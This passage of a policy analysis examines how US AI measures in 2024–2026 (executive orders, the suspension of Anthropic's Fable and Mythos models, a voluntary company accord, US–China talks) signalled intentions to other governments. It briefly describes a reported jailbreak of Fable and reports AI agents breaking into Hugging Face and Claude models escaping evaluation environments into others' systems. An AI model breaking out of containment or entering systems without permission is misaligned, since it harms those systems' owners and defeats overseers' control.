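| Threshold of 10^26 operations | The executive order | Same figure in Californian and Korean rules, and in New York's from January 2027 |

The middle column explains most of the pattern. The reporting duty depended on the order and ended with it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports routine, but it had not finalized it when Biden left office. ASG's *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI* (2024), an analysis by a consultancy, noted that the order made no recommendations for keeping AI oversight a priority under later administrations.

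The testing agreements survived even though they were voluntary. They gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service, but they didn't cover every frontier developer or require publication of the results. Both sides could easily have left but stayed, which suggests that the companies found government testing useful, or thought it unwise to refuse, under either president. The British government's web page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further companies that had joined those commitments by 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after the revocation.

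### Did other governments learn to discount executive orders?

They had good reason to, but the revocation itself should not have surprised them, because the Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order. Suppose that in mid-2024 an allied government thought Trump had an even chance of winning and a 90% chance of revoking the order if he won, and that his opponent would never revoke it. It would have put the chance of revocation at 45%. The election would have raised that estimate to 90%, and the revocation would have raised it to 100%. More than four-fifths of the increase would therefore have come from the election, and officials who knew the history of American executive orders had less to learn to begin with.

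None of the official statements on the British and Japanese institutes, the Paris summit or the Seoul commitments cites the order's fragility as a reason for a decision. This omission proves little, because governments seldom criticize an ally in a press release. Their conduct is better evidence. A government that had stopped paying attention to American executive action would have had no reason to react to the revocation, which was itself an executive order. In 2026 Ha Jung-woo still treated an American export control as a guide to future policy, although the executive branch can lift such a control as easily as it imposes one.

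The history of the 10^26 threshold suggests that other governments may find a number in an executive order convenient even when the order is a poor guide to future American law. California adopted the threshold eight months after the order's revocation, and a Korean law using the same figure took effect four months after that.

### Did institutions built in response outlive the order?

The foreign institutes outlived Biden's order, but they were mostly not a response to it. Britain announced its institute before Biden signed the order, and Japan credited the G7 and Britain for its own. No foreign institute needed the order for its budget or legal authority, so their survival is weak evidence that American signals have lasting effects. CAISI is a better test, because its predecessor was supposed to help carry out the order. CAISI kept the role of testing models, but "safety" was dropped from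 its name and it works for an administration with different priorities. Foreign partners could keep cooperating with it but could no longer assume that it had the same goals.

The Seoul commitments fit the claim best. They reproduced American wording, officials acknowledged the source, and they gained signatories after the revocation. But they were based on the July pledges, which were never part of the order and which Trump's revocation did not mention. The measure with the least legal force therefore had the clearest influence abroad. This counts against the theory that costly signals matter most, unless governments copied the pledges because doing so required little of them too.

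One episode can't show how far any of this applies elsewhere. No one can know whether Britain and Korea would have written similar pledges with the same companies in 2024 if the White House had collected none. The United States is also an unusual sender because most frontier developers are American, which gave foreign institutes a reason to stay on good terms with Washington whatever it did with its executive orders. The president who revoked the order belonged to the opposing party and had campaigned on revoking it. Allies might learn much more from a president who abandoned a safety measure that he or she had introduced, since they could not attribute the change to an election.

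## Case: the June 2026 US order, the suspension of Anthropic's models and the G7's response

American policy changed course in June 2026 without an election to explain it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and on 12 June his administration told Anthropic to cut off all foreign users' access to two of its models. The G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, on 15 June.

### From Mythos to a signed order

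In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critique from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces Trump's order to that announcement. The US government took roughly two months to organise a response.

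Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to the draft (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June, "quietly" according to The Washington Times (2026).

The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted no more than 14. The signed order allows 30, which is much closer to the industry figure.

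A foreign government could draw opposite conclusions from the order. An order that gives way to industry and creates no binding duties demands little of the government that issues it. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that agencies have to carry out this one from existing budgets. But this administration had campaigned against AI oversight, so even a mild order was informative. In a collection of expert reactions, Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said it might mark a formal shift from "AI innovation at all costs" to "AI innovation with caution" (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026, *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*).

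### How the order works

Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency before designating a covered frontier model.

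The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model before everyone else.

In the text published by the Federal Register, the government's access runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service also places the access before release to other trusted partners, but the Atlantic Council's introduction to its experts' comments places it before public release.

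The difference could matter a good deal. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order's actual wording, officials could have the model from 1 September, 61 days before the public. If the period were counted back from public release instead, they could get it on 2 October, a day after the partners. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part.

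The order sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and no procedure for officials to follow if they find something alarming during the review. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

That promise covers only the powers created by that one section. A later section preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The Center for American Progress calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order. The action did contradict the order's spirit, but a foreign ministry lawyer who read the whole order could have seen that its text did not prevent it.

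Other governments also had to work out which US agency to deal with. CAISI, the American member of the institutes' network, had led federal testing of AI models for national security risks. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the Atlantic Council's technology programmes, warned that a separate process for cyber capabilities could leave companies unsure which agency to work with. The problem is probably worse for foreign evaluators. They have a working relationship with CAISI, but the head of an intelligence agency now makes the key decision on cyber risk.

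### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was mostly restricted to vetted organisations, according to DW. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes Fable as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails for public use.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Americans could in principle have kept access, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains, so it disabled both models for everyone.

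News of a worldwide shutdown could therefore mislead people about what the US government had wanted. It had asked for a model that only Americans could use, which an ally might find more worrying than a shutdown. It made no exception for friendly countries, so the restriction applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese military laboratory.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic held that other public models could do the same work and that defenders used them for it every day. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively traces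 the report of the jailbreak to Amazon. The Council on Foreign Relations relays a different claim, that Anthropic had shared powerful versions of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The difference matters to allies because better safeguards would prevent a repeat if the jailbreak was the cause, but not if the US objected to a Korean company having access.

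Washington suspended Fable three days after its release, although Anthropic had done roughly what the new order encouraged and an allied government had helped to test the model. According to Anthropic's statement, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Read literally, the directive also cut off the British evaluators who had helped to test the model.

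The US government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported.

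While the restrictions were still in force, OpenAI changed its plans and on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and attributed it to a government request. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later. The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only.

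The OpenAI case is the best evidence for that conclusion, because the company delayed a public release when no law required it to. But it is only one release, and a licensing system would normally have criteria that an applicant could read. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

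### What the order and the suspension told allies

The Atlantic Council's experts wrote their comments right after the signing, before anyone knew of the suspension. Will LaRivee, a fellow there, thought the order would have little direct effect on the AI market and mattered mainly for the precedent it set and the signal it sent to companies and global partners. He thought cybersecurity had become one of the first visible limits on an otherwise pro-growth policy. He considered broad safety agreements unlikely under the world's current leaders, but found it more plausible that countries would agree on common benchmarks and on channels for warning one another about software flaws.

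For allied governments, the order raised the question of whether the United States would oversee its frontier developers at all, and the suspension raised the question of whether allies could rely on access to the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the two acts as steps in the same direction. In its account, the order hinted at American control over access by giving the government an exclusive early look at new models, and the export directive made that control explicit.

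Officials mostly responded to the suspension. In June an EU official insisted that Europe was not a security risk to the United States, Xinhua reported. In August Ha Jung-woo argued for Korean frontier models, partly because of the export control. At Evian the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that democracies had to regulate frontier models better to keep them from authoritarian regimes and others who might misuse them. But he added that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies" (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He did not mention Anthropic in those remarks, but he was probably referring to the suspension.

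The timing of a suspension is a greater concern than its length. If an 18-day suspension happened every year, users would lose the model for about 5% of the time, and most could switch to an older one. But an ally might lose its best defensive tool during a cyberattack, or find that access was being used as leverage in a trade dispute. A defence ministry may plan for these risks even if no official has threatened to cut off access.

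The American publication War on the Rocks argued that each unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also said the new restrictions could help Chinese competitors. This forecast is reasonable for companies choosing a supplier, but it fits the G7 governments less well, since they responded at Evian by asking for better access to American models.

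Some governments also appear to want independence, but some of the evidence for this predates the suspension. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, argues that the suspension accelerated an existing search for technological sovereignty. He lists several programmes, including the EU's InvestAI and France's PROQCIMA. But the European Commission announced InvestAI in February 2025, sixteen months before the suspension, and PROQCIMA develops quantum computers. These programmes show that European governments already wanted to depend less on the United States, as someone who doubts that national policy works as a signal would expect. Ha's remarks are better evidence of a reaction because he named the American measure.

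### What the G7 did and did not agree at Evian

The G7 summit of 15–17 June ended with a working session between the leaders and about a dozen technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes it as the second G7 summit at which leaders formally met private companies in this way.

The mood was apparently friendly. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), based on interviews with and readouts from five attendees, found little sign of the quarrel over Anthropic's models. The participants united around concern about China. Quartz (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind jointly urged the leaders to back an American-led effort to write shared international rules. Amodei's priorities included a common framework for controlling access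 to the most powerful models. His company had lost access to its foreign customers five days earlier, so he had an interest in rules that would make such decisions predictable.

News reports and later commentary differ on whether the G7 leaders issued a joint text on AI. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders pledged closer coordination in a joint statement. But Macron listed nine joint statements at his closing press conference, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals, and none was devoted to AI.

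Both accounts are accurate, because the passage on frontier models is a single paragraph in a statement about economic growth. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI with regulators and companies. It also asks the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encourages cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. South Korea, Kenya and Egypt also supported the statement. The statement contains no commitment to test models and no common threshold.

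In the same statement, the leaders called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". This was in a passage about energy supplies, so it was probably not a comment on the Anthropic directive, though a European diplomat could have cited it in objecting to the directive.

A second document, the G7 leaders' call on protecting minors online, has caused more confusion. Bitter writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. In context, the leaders were describing what would help research on children's safety, and the same sentence gives the purpose as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors’ safety". The agreement would be a real step towards a shared standard if it applied to frontier safety, but a method for measuring how a chatbot affects a 14-year-old would be of little use for measuring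 whether a model can break into a power company.

The leaders at Evian could have done more with the proposals they already had. *G7 France*, a publication prepared for the summit, had suggested that members commit to accepting each other's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents, which would have been mutual recognition. The leaders agreed only to talk about the risks. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026), from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, judged the summit more favorably, giving it a B for cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risks. It based the grade on the request to finance ministers and the encouragement to cybersecurity agencies, neither of which mentions evaluating a model.

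### Macron's platform and the trusted partners

Macron described a more ambitious plan from the discussions, a "platform for cooperation" among democracies that would jointly set common standards and share information about AI's effects on security. He presented it as agreed by the leaders and planned a September meeting where ministers would complete the work. However, he was speaking as the summit's host, and the growth statement that all seven leaders approved contains none of his wording about the platform.

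The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The term has been used in several senses. In the June order, a trusted partner is an organisation that receives a covered model early, ideally so that it can repair its defences. In Lutnick's letter of 26 June, it meant an organisation that the US government had approved to use Mythos 5. At Evian, it seems to have meant a country or its institutions, so an energy company in Lyon could qualify in one sense but not in another.

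The scheme would address what allies had most reason to resent about the directive, its failure to distinguish them from rivals. It would not make them less dependent, since Washington would presumably decide who was trusted. It could also affect their safety standards, because a partner country might quickly introduce certain security practices if access depended on them, much as the theory of coercion predicts. The public description of the scheme sets no such condition.

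Brookings (2026) recommended that the G7 accept the executives' offer to develop common standards, but with governments and civil society involved and with enforceable results. This advice addresses a weakness of standards written by the companies they apply to. However, the US order excludes mandatory licensing, so enforcement would have to come from other laws or other countries.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

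The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor reported that the companies had not yet seen the details when the White House invited them to a meeting on 4 August. The companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller developers who were not invited had to decide whether to take part without being able to read the framework.

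The White House did not plan to publish its framework. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), from the news site Axios, quotes an official saying that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The extra secrecy is therefore a choice, and other governments can learn from it, because an administration that wanted allies to copy its framework could easily have helped them by publishing it.

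The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, four months after Evian. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An allied government therefore could not learn from the framework whether a participating company was free to show it a covered model. By then the administration had also announced a separate pact with American developers.

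| Part of the US process | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| The danger tested | Public: skill at cyber operations |
| The tests | Classified |
| The threshold | Classified; agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Who decides | Public: the director of the NSA |
| The terms of the voluntary framework | Unclassified but unpublished |
| How an organisation becomes a trusted partner | No published criteria |
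| What follows if a model proves dangerous | Not set out in the order |

### Whether a classified test can become a shared standard

Many evaluators keep their questions private, with good reason. Developers who knew the tasks in a cyber test could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a realistic task may contain a method of attack. But a government can publish the rest of a standard, such as its rules on elicitation and uncertain results, without revealing any tasks. The United States has published none of this for its cyber benchmarks.

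The NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and rules on whether a model exceeds it, and outsiders cannot check either decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Published criteria would help a foreign hospital or bank see whether it could qualify. The assessors would reassure Congress more than they would reassure the French or Japanese governments, because they and the agencies they checked would all be American and work in secret.

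The United States could share the tests with selected allies. It already exchanges signals intelligence with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand through the Five Eyes arrangement. However, Five Eyes includes only two of the other six G7 countries and only three of the other nine members of the institutes' network. Sharing the tests only within it would exclude France, Japan and South Korea. A standard limited to Five Eyes might be useful, but it would split the network, which had been the most likely place to develop a wider standard.

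Allies could also learn roughly where the American threshold lies without seeing the tests. Suppose Britain's institute tests four models and they score 31%, 44%, 58% and 72%. If the NSA designates only the last two as covered, the American threshold corresponds to a British score between 44% and 58%. Each new designation could narrow the range. The method would work only if the American and British tests rank models in the same order and if Washington or the developers disclose which models are covered, which the order does not require. Britain would also not learn the reasons for the threshold. If the NSA later changed it, the British institute would notice only after a designation that did not fit the earlier ones.

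LaRivee's forecast looks half right on this evidence. Countries can warn one another about a flaw in a widely used program without agreeing on how to test the model that found it, and the G7's request to its cyber expert group is at least consistent with such cooperation. Common benchmarks are harder to reconcile with a classified process. Steven Tiell, another of the Atlantic Council's contributors, pointed out that even American states and hospitals would have to act on assessments they could not verify. Foreign regulators would be asked to take even more on trust, and the people they represent have less influence over Washington than Americans do.

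Shared testing may depend more on foreign evaluators' access to the models than on whether the NSA's benchmarks are secret. Britain's institute tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch without needing the NSA's tasks, because Anthropic gave it access to the model. Evaluators in several countries could continue this kind of testing and compare their methods openly, while the NSA kept its own test for its own purposes. The June directive interrupted that access for 18 days, and the unpublished framework leaves open whether developers can still offer it for covered models.

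## Case: the September 2026 company accord and the US–China talks

On 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a further dialogue on AI by November. Three days later President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six American companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he also rejected calls to cooperate with Beijing.

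A foreign official could reasonably have seen this as a reversal within a week. But the two positions are compatible if Washington wanted warnings about Chinese accidents without shared limits on development. Trump had come close to saying so at the September summit. He agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

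### One page of commitments, one page of signatures

The accord is only two pages long, including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
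2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

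The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord a different title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but lists the same six companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) names only five executives and leaves out Musk, but it was listing people at the White House meeting, so six is the right number of companies. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 White House pledges, did not sign.

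The clause on hacking followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. In July about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In those cases the danger arose during testing, so a testing standard also needs rules for containing models while they are being evaluated.

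The accord goes further on outside review than Californian law, which leaves it optional. But none of the four layers specifies a test, or a score at which a company should hold a model back. Two companies could therefore check for different dangers in different ways and both satisfy their auditors.

### What the accord cost, and who could drop it

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody announced a way to enforce it, so a company that wanted to leave could stop hiring auditors. Trump said that companies should police themselves, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse.

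The accord carried very little political risk for the president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents had said they were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Even a government with no interest in binding rules would have had good reason to sign.

The accord may be evidence that binding American rules are less likely. The Biden administration had presented its 2023 pledges as a first step towards binding obligations. The 2026 text says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Suppose an observer had put the chance of binding rules at 0.30. Suppose also that a government planning such rules would collect pledges with probability 0.4, since it might focus on Congress instead, while one hoping to avoid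 them would collect pledges with probability 0.8. After the signing, the observer's estimate should fall to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 0.18. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", which would suggest that rules could follow, but he doesn't decide what the government does next.

The companies bear more of the burden, since they have to pay auditors every year and give board members time to read the reports. For other governments, the accord is therefore better evidence of what these companies will do in 2027 than of what American law will require. Even that evidence could go out of date quickly. By 21 November, less than two months after the signing, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) described Huang as Nvidia's former chief executive. His successor may not feel morally bound by his signature.

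Trump also said that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. If he gave the board staff, money and access to models, it would be a stronger signal to other governments than the accord.

### European, British and Chinese policy around the accord

The voluntary American accord did not change what other governments could demand of the companies. Signatories that sell general-purpose models in Europe still have duties under the AI Act, and the European Commission had sent its first information requests four weeks before the accord. If the companies do arrange outside audits, the Commission could presumably ask to see the results and might use them as evidence under the Act.

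Britain tabled its clause on powers over AI companies in October, within weeks of the signing. Governments rarely draft legislation that quickly, so work on the clause had probably begun before the accord. In December British ministers were still putting an international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. Neither fact is good evidence that the accord influenced British policy.

China's foreign ministry spoke about the talks with Washington before and after the accord. On 28 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through the AI dialogue and wanted the UN to have the central role in global governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). When a journalist asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

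Mao's brief answer in October, the week after Trump's remarks, is poor evidence that the Chinese position had hardened. She had been just as brief a month earlier, when she said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (凤凰卫视, *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？*, 2026).

### From Geneva to New York

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that China sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. The talks produced no joint statement or project.

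Singer considers the meeting a failure. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* is less critical, and treats a calm conversation between such competitors as meaningful in itself. It also explains the make-up of the Chinese delegation differently. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the delegation, which suggests that Beijing saw AI partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks.

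In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each side already wanted this for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. This fits cheap-talk theory, since the two sides' interests coincided on this point.

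The Trump administration showed little interest in such talks until April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Guo announced on 19 May that they had agreed to start a government dialogue. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the models away from non-state actors.

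MacCarthy and Schonander thought Executive Order 14409 gave Washington something to bring to the talks. Even a domestic measure that is a weak signal of future law can help negotiators by giving them a procedure to describe. But the order's benchmarks are classified and the framework that followed is unpublished, so American officials may have had little they could show.

Prospects for the September talks looked poor. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent nevertheless proposed a notification system for AI incidents when he met the Chinese vice-premier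 He Lifeng in New York on 20 September.

Chinese accounts of that meeting presented AI as part of the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has AI in its headline but only one sentence about it, at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that He and Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (焦 and 王, 2026, *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识 双方就人工智能进行首次对话*).

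This arrangement avoids Geneva's mismatch, since each side now has a senior economic official in charge. But Singer warns against trading chips for safety promises, and MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks altogether. Officials who are also bargaining over tariffs may find this advice hard to follow. They also need to bring people who know how to test a model.

### One dialogue under two names

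*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments published statements that included the incident channel and the November dialogue. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) noted that the Chinese statement was one page long and light on detail.

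The two governments used different names for the talks. China's foreign ministry announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference may be trivial, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. But it would matter if a Chinese official took the American name to mean only systems far beyond human ability, because that would exclude most of the models that could cause an incident soon.

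Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the plans for November in more detail. It cited people close to the Chinese negotiators who said that September had left too little time for specifics. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said the two sides could discuss how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They could also settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. It also relayed a suggestion from Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, that California could move first if the federal government was slow. California can't sign a treaty with China, but it could share its experience of collecting incident reports.

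Bessent gave the American version in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and confirmed they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his warning that competition would continue.

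The remark about testing came closer to a shared standard than anything in the September statements, but it described an American expectation. China's public summary had not listed pre-release testing as a subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An exchange of best practices would also not oblige either country to adopt them.

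### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That day Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

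Bessent named a more definite result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. This covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is vaguer. For example, an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds would count as involved in the decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the summit. The understanding also has little to do with testing commercial models before release.

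It is unclear whether the promised dialogue met separately in November. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue, and the results Bessent listed afterwards, as AsiaOne reported them, came from the leaders' own meeting. The two countries may have compared testing methods in private, but the public results were an undefined phrase about guardrails and an understanding about military force. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

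Over six months, Trump said that competitors find it hard to agree on guardrails, accepted an incident channel, rejected calls for cooperation and endorsed minimum guardrails. Treasury Secretary Bessent's position changed much less. A Chinese analyst might reasonably rely more on Bessent's statements to predict what US officials will discuss, and more on Trump's to predict what they will be allowed to concede.

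### Safety as containment, filing as censorship

Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that American safety policy is meant to hold China back. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told them that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

Some American advocates of safety encourage this view. In a 12 September essay, Amodei called for slower development on safety grounds and also said a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the talks to produce safety agreements that constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing, and Amodei refused a Chinese think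 tank's request for access to Mythos.

American policy in November gave Beijing more reasons for suspicion. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. That day a journalist asked Mao Ning about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that Mao objected to ideological lines and "closed, exclusive" circles (translated from Chinese).

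Some evidence also counts against the containment reading. The September accord places no demands on Chinese companies, and the June directive on Anthropic's models blocked British users as well as Chinese ones. The government's request to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a security review is stronger evidence. Delaying an American product gives Chinese rivals time to catch up, so a government that cared only about containment would have had little reason to request a delay.

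Containment therefore explains American chip policy much better than American testing policy. But the same officials speak for both. Bessent said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which makes safety and supremacy sound like the same goal.

An American observer can make a similar mistake about China. Its compulsory filing for public AI services looks like political control because the tests behind it mostly concern what a model may say. American officials have had related worries for years. After Geneva, they complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to Geopolitechs, they probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

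This reading is largely right about the filing rules but too sweeping as a description of all Chinese work on AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that its results were similar to his company's. Yuyuan Tantian's proposals for November concerned models that escape or get out of control, which has no obvious connection to censorship. A sceptic could reply that a laboratory's research doesn't bind Chinese developers, and a commentary account doesn't bind the government. A compulsory test for cyber or biological dangers would be more convincing evidence, and Chinese regulators could require one through the existing filing system.

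### An imagined alert

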